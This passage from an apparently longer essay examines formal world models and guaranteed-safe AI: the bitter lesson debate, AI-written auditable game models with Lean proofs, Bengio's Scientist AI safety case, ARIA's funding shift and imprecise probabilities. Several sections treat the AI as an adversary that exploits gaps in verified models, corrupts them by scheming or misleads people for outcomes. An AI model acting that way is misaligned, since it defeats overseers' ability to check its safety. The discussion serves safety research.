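Defenders can also search for omissions, as the agent that attacked lean-zip did, and they can start before anyone uses the system. However, an attacker needs only one serious omission that the defenders missed. Defenders must also check the verifier, and Fonseca and colleagues point out that this matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

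### Restricting what the adversary can touch

One reply is to give the AI system fewer ways to act, so that the model has less to cover. For example, a program could cause the seL4 crash only if it had permission to carry out a particular series of memory operations. Two standard toolkits for building systems on seL4 don't give their components that permission, so those components couldn't use the flaw even while nobody knew about it. In the 2026 ARIA thesis, Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

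The number of moves matters less than whether people can describe what the moves do. A controller that can switch a heater on or off once a minute has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible plans for a day. The drying-room proof covers all of them in a few lines because every switch affects the temperature in a known way. Dolev and Yao's saboteur has infinitely many plans, but they are all built from a few operations whose effects are known exactly.

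Even a narrow interface can have effects that nobody modelled. For instance, a program can leak a secret through how long it takes to respond. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, says the kernel's confidentiality proof doesn't cover such timing channels. Restricting the interface also depends on the software that enforces the restriction, and people disagree about how many unknown flaws such software contains. A monitor that compares events with the model may catch some surprises, but only those that affect what it measures.

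Restrictions help least when the AI system's output is advice to a person. A limit of 1,000 characters keeps the messages short, but engineers have no list of operations from which to work out what each message could persuade someone to do. They can still restrict what the person can do afterwards, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. The proof would then cover the payment system, and would have to allow for the AI system persuading both people to sign.

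## Does the bitter lesson count against formal world models?

A page of code that predicts people's rock-paper-scissors moves as well as a current neural network may fall behind the networks built ten years from now. In his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Turing Award winner Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually do far better than methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject.

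Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding expert knowledge may be the only way to improve a system. Over a longer period, the growth in computation matters more than the added knowledge. Researchers find this bitter because building in their own understanding is satisfying and always helps at first.

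### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves.

Sutton's third case is a speech recognition contest that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Entrants who built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to those who used statistical methods and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from images now perform much better.

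Sutton thinks search and learning are the only two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build in, so he argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

An auditable model of a hospital ward seems to be just what Sutton warns against, because it would describe objects and several agents in terms that experts chose. Sutton's essay isn't about safety, but someone could extend it into an argument against auditable models:

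1. In the long run, search and learning with more computation beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject.
2. Predicting what an AI system's actions will do to the world is a subject of this kind.
3. Auditable models rely on people's knowledge in a way that more computation can't remove.
4. Auditable models will therefore fall further and further behind black boxes in accuracy.
5. A useful guarantee needs a model about as accurate as the best one available.
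6. Auditable models will therefore not support useful guarantees.

A defender of auditable models has to reject at least one of premises 1, 2, 3 and 5.

### How reliable is the historical pattern?

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. One feature raised the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture something, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that a self-taught program would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

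DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone and surpassed programs that used expert knowledge, but that took two decades. Nielsen complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, and an engineer who has to certify a power grid controller this decade can't plan around such an uncertain timeline.

Sutton's vision example also relies on some human knowledge. Modern networks, as Sutton mentions, still use convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same on the left of a picture as on the right, which is a symmetry of space.

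Large language models are harder to classify. In ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers notes that a program can generate unlimited chess games, whereas people have to write the text that language models learn from. Scaling these models has therefore made them more dependent on human knowledge. Sutton partly agrees. In a September 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he described language models as a way of both using massive computation and putting in lots of human knowledge, and expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

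Rogers also separates the claim that computation has historically beaten built-in knowledge from the much stronger claim that scale is all anyone needs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* comes close to the stronger claim, crediting scale for everything from GPT-2's sentences to GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. Sutton doesn't go that far. In BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70.

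The first premise is therefore a reasonable bet about the long run, but not a law. The second premise depends heavily on what the model represents. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more to fields where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Persuasion fits that description much better than an electricity grid does.

### What happened to built-in structure at larger scale

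*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a case in which a larger model did not need the built-in structure that a smaller one did. Researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of two language models, one with 104 billion parameters and the other with a trillion. The smaller model needed a specially hand-designed reward to lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own work. The larger model developed both habits without one. This is the pattern Sutton describes, though two models are too few to show at what size the reward becomes unnecessary.

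Built-in structure did better in a study of neural networks that predict the forces on atoms. If someone turns a molecule around, the forces on its atoms turn with it. A researcher can design a network that always respects this symmetry, or let the network learn it from examples. The error of either kind falls roughly as

error = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where N measures scale and a and b are constants for a given design. If the symmetry affected only a, it would lower the error by the same percentage at every scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, whose results *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarises, found that b also depends on the design and that networks with the symmetry built in kept their advantage as scale grew.

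A difference in b can matter a lot. Suppose two networks start with equal errors, but b is 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other. After a thousandfold increase in N, the first network's error falls by a factor of about 32 and the second's by a factor of about 16.

The reward in *Ring-Zero* was a rule about how to reason, and a large enough model could find a good way to reason on its own. The symmetry is an exact fact about molecules, so making a network larger could not prove it wrong. The statements in a world model are supposed to be facts of this sort, which is encouraging. However, the networks with this symmetry built in are still black boxes, because almost all of their parameters are unreadable. The result supports building in what people know for certain, but it gives much less support to requiring that people be able to read everything else. There are also few exact facts about human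 behaviour to build in.

### Facts, language and concepts

People can contribute a model's facts, the language used to state them, and the concepts the facts are about. The third premise is that more computation can't remove an auditable model's dependence on human knowledge. That is plausible for only one of these three contributions.

A fact such as "the heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute" need not come from an expert. A program could estimate the figure from the thermometer's records, and Ammann suggests that AI systems could also mine the scientific literature for hypotheses. Someone still has to take the measurements because, as Sutton told Patel, a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. Black boxes also need data, so this weakness isn't specific to auditable models. It also doesn't make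 sense to throw away facts that people already have. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning everything from scratch would probably take an enormous amount of computation.

The choice of language can do more harm. A language whose basic terms are solid objects will describe a billiard table easily and a cloud awkwardly, and Sutton's warning about built-in ideas of objects would apply to it. But a general programming language can express any model, and a search can define new terms in it as needed. If a good model is long in that language, more computation allows the search to try longer programs. This removes most of the limit on what a search can find, though a long model is still hard to read.

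The problem is the concepts that a world model uses. Sutton doesn't object to world models themselves, and in *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) he calls for agents that plan with them, but these agents would continually create their own abstractions. Suppose such an agent finds that the best predictor of the drying room's temperature is an unnamed combination of 40 sensor readings. A caretaker can't say whether a claim about this combination is plausible, and more computation will probably produce more such combinations.

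People can learn new concepts, though. Wind chill is a formula that combines temperature and wind speed, and many people now use it to decide what to wear. So an auditable model can use concepts its auditors don't yet have, as long as they can learn them. But the model is still limited by what people can learn, and faster computers don't raise that limit.

### Can a search be limited to readable models?

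Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of anything that scales well across many processors, such as learning and search. Ammann wants AI systems built with those methods to help experts write formal models and prove things about those models. But Ammann would not automate the modelling completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI system could then corrupt the model.

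Nielsen observed that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, which is a good reply to the idea that the bitter lesson rules out anything symbolic. AI agents now write a good deal of software, including lean-zip, the verified compression program. Learning produced the agents, but the programs they write are still ordinary code that people can read.

Some of Sutton's recent remarks fit this reply too. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. The system can evaluate them by checking whether a formal proof is valid or a program runs successfully. Sutton's examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes software.

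In a related argument, Patel suggested to Sutton that if AI systems become able to do research, the number of researchers will grow with computation, and carefully crafted solutions might then scale as well as learning does. Sutton was not persuaded, and asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when AlphaZero had improved by dropping human knowledge. He accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because people get locked into the first approach.

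Even if nobody gets locked in, Ammann's reply faces a more serious objection. If a search may return only auditable models, the error of the models it finds can never fall below that of the best auditable model that exists, however much computation it uses. Suppose that model is wrong in 8% of cases. More computation might cut the error of black-box models from 10% to 5% and then to 2%, while the search for auditable models reaches 8% and stays there. Sutton observed the same kind of plateau in systems with built-in knowledge.

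Relying on people as auditors also conflicts with an older principle of Sutton's. *Self Verification, The Key to AI* argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself, because otherwise a person has to check it. Checking may also be slow. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. But a black box that recommended the diet would need the same years of testing, so the delay is partly a problem of gathering evidence rather than of reading the model.

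The objection proves that requiring readable models limits how accurate they can be, but not that the limit is low. On average, prospect theory, a readable formula, predicted how people value lotteries almost as well as any model could, so a search without the readability rule could have gained very little there. But for predicting protein shapes, the rule would have excluded AlphaFold. Auditors can raise the limit somewhat by learning new concepts or by dividing a model into parts that different experts can check.

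How much a filter excludes also depends on whether a person or a computer applies it. Mathematicians could accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a computer checked it, but a rule that people must read every line would have excluded it. People have to judge a world model's assumptions themselves, so the objection is strongest where an accurate model needs thousands of separate assumptions. A model of a cell does, and a model of a person may.

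### Does a guarantee need the most accurate model?

Chess programs are built to win games, and speech and vision programs are built to recognise as many words or images as possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover every situation in the specification, including ones that have never come up.

AlphaZero used the rules of chess to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game instead, and played about as well. So a program can win without using human knowledge of the rules to look ahead. But proving that White can force checkmate in five moves requires the rules. A program using a learned model that was right about 99.99% of moves might win almost as many games, yet a proof based on that model would fail if it wrongly ruled out Black's one good reply. The rules are a short, readable world model, and more computation has not removed the need for them in such proofs.

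More scale doesn't necessarily provide this kind of assurance. In February 2026, Econlib described a theoretical model by the economist Joshua Gans in which larger AI systems are better on average but still make surprising errors. Users who see only the average can't tell where those errors are. Sutton similarly told Patel that the standard training method solves the problems in its data, but nothing in the method makes the solution carry over well to new problems.

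*Epistemic Compression* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the bitter lesson holds only in stable conditions, and that simple methods using expert knowledge do better when conditions shift. The experiments on changing a cell's genes, where simple rules beat large networks, fit this claim quite well, but Centaur's success with unfamiliar psychological tasks doesn't. Even where a simple method does better on average in new conditions, that doesn't guarantee safety.

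So a guarantee doesn't need the most accurate model. Accuracy still matters, because a less accurate model has to allow for a wider range of outcomes. If engineers know only that the heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute, they can let it run when the room is below 47 degrees. If they learn that the true maximum is 2.5, they can let it run up to 47.5. The better model adds only half a degree, which is little reason to accept a black box. But if the best auditable model of a drug had to allow for effects ten times stronger than the real ones, doctors might not be permitted to give any dose, and the bitter lesson would then count against the guarantee.

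Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab together in 2026, also raise a difficulty for fixed models. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that approximations have to be updated continuously. A company might retrain a black box overnight, while a new audit could take weeks. Bounds reduce this problem because they go out of date more slowly than exact estimates. As the heater ages, its output might drift from 2 degrees a minute to 1.8, and "at most 3" would still be true. But the first time someone wheeled in hot bricks, the bound could fail as suddenly as the estimate.

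## Can AI write the models that people then audit?

A language model can draft a formal model from a written description, so experts no longer have to write one by hand. A computer can then test the draft against recorded observations and send back a list of its mistakes. Most research on this method has used games, which are a favourable case because their rules are exact and a program can play thousands of rounds without harming anyone.

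### How the loop works

Suppose a language model has to write a program that predicts the temperature of the drying room one minute ahead. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the room and some temperature records, then writes a program. In the first version, the heater might add 2 degrees every minute.
2. A computer runs the program on every record and compares its predictions with what happened.
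3. The computer returns the errors. For example, the program predicted 44 degrees at 10:15, when the door was open, but the thermometer showed 43.
4. The language model writes several corrected versions, such as one in which an open door halves the heating. A search keeps the versions with the fewest errors and asks for further changes to those.
5. If the AI system can act, it tries something new, such as opening the door with the heater off, and adds the result to the records.

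The searches that found short programs for people's choices worked in much the same way.

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. It could simply look up the answers in a table of the records, so researchers often favour shorter programs or test programs on new data. Even a short program may be wrong about things that haven't happened yet. If nobody has ever wheeled hot bricks into the room, the records can't show that a program is wrong to leave them out.

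### From box-pushing puzzles to proofs

*WorldCoder* (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, describes an agent that writes a Python program about its environment as it explores. The agent learned puzzles such as Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, from far fewer moves than deep reinforcement learning needs. *PoE-World* (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, replaces the single program with many small ones, each covering one regularity, and multiplies their weighted predictions together. The researchers used it to model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. An auditor can read each small program, but the overall prediction also depends on the weights.

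In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn a game's written rules and some example play into a program. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this method did at least as well as having the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choose moves directly. But Javier Aguilar Martín found in 2026 that a program of this kind can correctly predict every move in a sample and still lose because it lacks one important rule.

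In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) went further and had an AI agent prove theorems about rules it had learned. They tested the agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players aren't told the rules or goals. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each a short program with a plain-language claim, a description of when it applies, and a check that compares it with any recorded move. The agent may not make another move while any hypothesis contradicts a recorded one.

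Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 742 hypotheses, withdrew 143, and then merged hypotheses that overlapped. In one game, where buttons move coloured tiles, it replaced eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button with the single rule that pressing a button rearranges the tiles. This rule makes some proofs very short. For example, rearranging tiles doesn't change their colours, so if someone repaints the only yellow tile, no sequence of presses can fill the yellow slot.

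The finished models had a median of six object types and ten rules, which is short enough for a person to read. The agent also cleared all 183 levels. In another game, the merged rules accepted more than 99% of valid moves on screens the agent had never seen, compared with 67–70% for the hypotheses before merging. Simplifying the model seems to have made it more accurate in new situations.

### When a correct proof gives the wrong answer

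The hardest test was to prove that a level can't be won. Pan and colleagues took two levels of a game in which each action costs something, and set the budget one unit below the cheapest possible win. To prove that such a level is impossible, the agent can look for a function V that gives each state w a number satisfying two conditions:

V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(next state) for every legal move, and V(w) ≤ 0 at the goal.

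If these hold, V at the start is at most the cost of the first move plus V at the second state, which is at most the cost of the first two moves plus V at the third, and so on to the goal. Every win therefore costs at least V at the start. If that number is 19 and the budget is 18, nobody can win.

The agent produced a complete Lean proof in all six of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary coding tools, produced none in twelve runs. But two of the agent's six proofs gave the wrong minimum cost, 20 instead of 19 in one and 47 instead of 36 in the other. Lean checked both proofs correctly, but the rules the agent had learned left out moves that the lowest-cost win needed. The rules for one level, for instance, omitted the fact that a block collects fuel by growing onto it.

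When the researchers told the agent only that a cheaper win existed, it explored further, found the faulty rules and proved correct bounds. The researchers later checked the proofs' conditions against the game's own code and showed that five of the six original impossibility results extend to the real game. This is good evidence that readable rules make mistakes easier to repair. However, the researchers knew about the cheaper win because they had searched the game exhaustively, and nobody can do that for a hospital ward. Pan and colleagues also say they have not yet tested the method with random events, delayed feedback or much hidden information.

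### Connecting the rules to the world

Programs like WorldCoder's take symbolic inputs, such as a list of objects and their positions, but a camera provides only pixels. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to convert pixels into symbols. People wrote all the rules of two simple grid worlds in a temporal logic, and the network learned to recognise things like walls, doors and lava in pictures without being given labels for them. It received only a few yes-or-no labels for each whole sequence of moves, such as whether the agent reached the goal, and had to find an interpretation of the pictures that fitted both the labels and the rules.

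In the first grid world, where an agent slides across ice until it hits something, the system solved every puzzle within 20 moves, compared with 69% for a purely neural world model. In the second, the agent has to open a door between two rooms. The researchers changed the door so that it opened and closed at every step, then replaced the written rules without changing the network. The system solved 95% of these puzzles, while the neural model solved 7%.

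This comparison shows how useful correct rules are, but not that an AI system could have found them, because people supplied all the rules. Andreoni and colleagues also assume that nothing is random and that a single picture shows everything relevant. A neural network that nobody can read still links the pictures to the word "lava". If the network mistakes lava for floor, the agent will walk into it even though people can read the rules it follows.

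### What happens without observations to test against?

An AI system will often have only a description of the situation it needs to model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write a model from such a description. Its benchmark has 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments for testing the scoring method, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations involving things like scarce resources, and 14 situations where the right action depends on local culture.

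Five language models had to turn each description into a *partially observable stochastic game*. This is a formal model that lists the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state and what each player can see. The main results cover 410 first attempts.

Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a strict check for errors such as probabilities that didn't add up to 1 or actions that led to nonexistent states. But only 28 of those 134 matched the model that the researchers had written for the same game.

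To measure how close the others came, the researchers first matched up players, states and actions that had different names. They then compared everything that could happen in the first three steps. *Coverage* is the share of the reference model's structure that the generated model reproduces. *Precision* is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The F1 score combines them:

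F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

A model with 80% coverage and 20% precision, for example, scores 0.32. The valid game models averaged 0.366, and half scored below 0.18.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest average, 0.17, although all 27 of its game models ran. In a bidding game, it invented bid levels that the description had ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly erred by leaving things out. Their precision was 77% to 86%, but their coverage was only 21% to 38%.

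Small changes in a description's wording also affected the models. In one scenario, a workplace robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the description set this in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from examining evidence to acting in two steps. When the description set it in the United States and mentioned Native Americans, Llama 3.3 wrote a chain of 16 states. Neither model's text contained a stereotype. An automatic checklist of what each model should include would have missed most differences like this, because naming a country barely changed the checklist scores.

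### How much does the low score mean?

An F1 of 0.366 may be better than it sounds. Two people could describe the drying room correctly, one with a single state called "warm" and the other with a state for each degree, and the metric would penalise the difference. Three of the ten toy models, which people had written by hand, scored only 0.68 to 0.78, and Djaffal and colleagues attribute this to differences in detail. When they rescored the game models with a different method, each language model's average rose to between 0.52 and 0.82. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games have several reasonable descriptions.

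For the games, the researchers also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning and counted first attempts without repairs, though reasoning and repairs might have helped. They had designed a review in which people would mark what each open-ended model must include, may include and must not include, but they had not yet run it. They also did not measure whether the differences would lead a planner to choose worse actions.

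Another weakness of F1 for safety proofs is that it treats additions and omissions as equally bad. An extra possibility can make a proof harder or the guarantee vacuous, but an omitted one can make the guarantee false, so coverage matters more than F1. In the games, coverage was between 31% and 56%, depending on the language model, though the language model may just have divided up some of the missing structure differently. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to trust a model just because it runs. The low coverage in open-ended situations is especially worrying because those are closest to the cases where AI systems would deal with people.

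### When the winning program forecasts an epidemic

AI-written programs can also do well on real-world data. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google combined a language model with a tree search, which keeps many versions of a program and focuses the search on promising ones. One task was to forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions, using past data. Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the official ensemble forecast, which combines predictions from many expert teams.

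People can read the code of all these programs, but the code doesn't always show how the model makes its forecasts. Fifty lines of Python can call a standard library to fit 500 decision trees, and the forecast then depends on the trees. An epidemiologist could object to the choice of data but would have no basis for disputing any particular tree. If a program instead calculates infections from a contact rate and a recovery time, an epidemiologist can dispute both numbers. The search scored programs on accuracy and gave no credit for readability, so winning isn't evidence that a program can be audited.

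The same method could help measure the expressiveness ceiling, though. Researchers could run the search twice, once with no restriction and once allowing only programs in which every fitted number has a meaning epidemiologists recognise. The gap between the best scores would show roughly how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

Like the forecasts of poaching, a forecast of admissions may fail once policy changes. To judge an AI system's proposal to close schools, a program would have to predict what would happen if they closed, and data on past admissions alone isn't enough for that.

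### Scientist AI: keeping many theories at once

A search that returns a single program hides any doubt about whether it is the right one. Suppose the records of the drying room fit two theories. Under the first, which has a probability of 90%, the heater is sound and the chance of overheating today is 0.1%. Under the second, the heater is failing and the chance is 20%. Someone who keeps only the likelier theory will report a risk of 0.1%. Averaging over both gives

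0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2.1%.

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, takes the second approach on a much larger scale. In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design, announced a formal safety case for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper that presents the safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability of any statement in ordinary language, given all the evidence.

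The training data separate facts from what people say about them. "The caretaker wrote that the thermometer is accurate" is recorded as a fact about the caretaker. "The thermometer is accurate" is a separate statement whose probability the Predictor must estimate, and it may be a good explanation of why the caretaker wrote the note. This separation should stop the Predictor from just repeating what people tend to say. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it should not teach the Predictor to mislead people in order to bring about an outcome.

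For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as "the heater's thermostat is worn", which people can read afterwards. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and averages over them. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

The main new result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause the specified harm even behind the guardrail:

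probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group that scores equally well on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors that all hide the same danger. They think C is small because training does not directly reward such errors.

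These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't supply either number. Its guarantee is also relative to the evidence. If the data contain no sign that a drug is toxic, an honest Predictor will underestimate the danger without violating the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues also exclude hostile questions and deliberate misuse from the theorem's scope. They state what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished method for it.

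Scientist AI would be easier to audit than an ordinary black box, but it would not be an auditable model, because its Predictor is still a neural network. People can read only a sample of its reasons for a particular answer, and a different question will produce different reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could also contain beliefs that no statement expresses. In the 2024 paper's ranking, Scientist AI is closest to level 2, a learned generator of readable theories.

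### Why ARIA moved £18 million into tools

ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI for this kind of modelling. According to its programme page, up to five teams would spend three and a half months on full proposals, and one non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, before choosing a winner.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple therefore expected that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy would arrive anyway. The programme put the money into the tools that AI systems and people would use to write models and check proofs. Ammann adds in the 2026 thesis that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful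 AI only with verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Neither reason addresses how much a readable model can express. Relying on general AI progress seems reasonable so far, since Pan and colleagues used commercially available language models to write their game models and proofs. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train on the new tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. The checker does make it hard to pass off an invalid proof, but an AI that is better at writing proofs might also be better at finding a false assumption that makes a proof easy.

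### Who checks a model that grows faster than people can read?

Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. If they produce world models at a similar rate, people won't be able to read everything, and reading a random sample won't help much. Suppose a model has 10,000 assumptions, 10 of which are false, and experts check 100 chosen at random. They have about a 10% chance of checking even one of the false assumptions.

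Knowing which assumptions a safety proof relies on would help people audit a model. Pan and colleagues put one false rule into a correct game model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move where the model and the game disagreed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts when given the model and its proof, and in 29 when also given a list of the rules the proof relied on. Telling it exactly which rule was false raised the number only to 30. A proof checker can produce such a list automatically, and people could then ignore any part of the model that the safety proof doesn't use. But the auditor in this study was an AI system that could test its suspicions by playing the game. People checking a model of a hospital would need much slower and riskier experiments.

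ARIA is paying for tools that would make the reading easier. Ammann wants them to flag unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, record where each choice came from, and show people which changes most need their attention. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Part of the problem would remain, because people would have to trust whatever selects what they see. Ammann says it is an open question how far the plan depends on AI systems being reliable and well aligned.

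Some changes to a model don't need a human reader. Suppose an AI system revises the heater's limit from 3 degrees a minute to 3.5. The new model allows everything the old one did and more, so a proof that the room is safe under the new model also covers the old one. The change can make the proof fail, but it can't hide a danger that the old model included. A computer can often confirm that a revision only adds possibilities, and accept it at once. A revision from 3 degrees to 2.5 rules out heating rates that the old model allowed, so someone has to check the evidence for it. Both of the wrong bounds that Pan and colleagues found came from rules that excluded too much.

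People could therefore spend their time on the claims that restrict what can happen. There would be fewer of these to read, but they are the claims that make a model useful. If AI systems add possibilities faster than people can approve restrictions, the model will stay sound but allow the controller to do less and less, until the controller may never turn the heater on.

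## How do imprecise probabilities let a model admit what it does not know?

The heater's limit of 3 degrees a minute describes what can happen, but not how often. People often know a little more than that. A traffic engineer might have good evidence that the chance of a pedestrian stepping off a certain kerb in any given second is between 1% and 5%, but no good reason to pick a number in between. An *imprecise probability* is a range or set of probabilities, so the engineer can put the whole range into the model. Picking a single probability, such as 2%, would mean claiming to know more than the engineer does, and treating the pedestrian's step as nondeterministic would leave out the evidence for the range.

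### Known and unknown chances

Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue for the same prize, because they know that the chance of red is one in three, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two in three. Many of them also prefer a bet on "any colour but red" to a bet on "any colour but blue", because they know that the chance of winning the first is two in three.

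The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains why no single set of numbers fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, someone who maximises the chance of winning and prefers red to blue must think r > b. But preferring blue or yellow to red or yellow means b + y > r + y, so b > r.

Daniel Ellsberg published this puzzle in 1961. A bet on red involves *risk*, because its chance is known, while a bet on blue involves *ambiguity*, also known as Knightian uncertainty. Some experiments suggest that these choices are less common than people used to think, and one explanation for them is that people suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage. Engineers still have a reason to distinguish risk from ambiguity, because a certificate that depends on half the unknown marbles being blue gives little assurance if nobody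 has looked in the urn.

### Credal sets

A *credal set* is the set of probability distributions that a model treats as possible. For the urn, it contains every distribution with r = 1/3 and b + y = 2/3. The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the highest. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while both are 1/3 for red. The two are linked by

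upper(X) = 1 − lower(not X),

so a proof that a system stays safe with probability at least 99% is also a proof that it fails with probability at most 1%.

The term "imprecise probability" owes much to the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Walley distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it from cases where there may be no correct probability. The urn is an example of the first, because it holds a definite number of blue marbles. A pedestrian whose mood changes from minute to minute could be an example of the second, since they may have no fixed chance of stepping out. A credal set can cover both cases.

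*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a standard rule for making decisions with credal sets: choose the action with the best worst-case expected result. In the urn, this rule makes the two choices that no single distribution could explain. It picks red over blue, because the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue. It also picks "any colour but red" over "any colour but blue", because their worst chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

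Under this rule, tossing a coin can help. A bet on only blue or only yellow has no guaranteed chance of winning, but someone who lets a fair coin choose between them wins with probability ½b + ½y = 1/3, whatever the urn contains.

Theorists usually require a credal set to be *convex*, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. As Kosoy explains, including the mixtures doesn't change the worst case. If the extreme members give expected winnings of $10 and $50, any mixture of them gives an amount in between, so the worst case is still $10.

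### What makes a coarse model sound

Ranges of probability also arise when a model groups situations with different probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian reading a phone steps into the road with probability 0.01 each second, and one chasing a ball does so with probability 0.05. The car's cameras can't tell them apart, so its model has a single state for both, "on the pavement".

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition of when a coarse model like this is a *sound abstraction* of a more detailed system. It has four ingredients:

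- The detailed system's dynamics, f : X → ΔX, give the probabilities of the next state for each detailed state in X.
- A is the set of coarse states.
- The abstraction relation, a : X → P(A), gives the coarse states that fit each detailed state.
- The coarse model's dynamics, g : A → ΔA, give the probabilities of the next coarse state.

The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side does. In words, let the real system take a step and then describe the result coarsely. The answer must be among those that the coarse model gives if someone describes the starting point first and then lets the model take the step.

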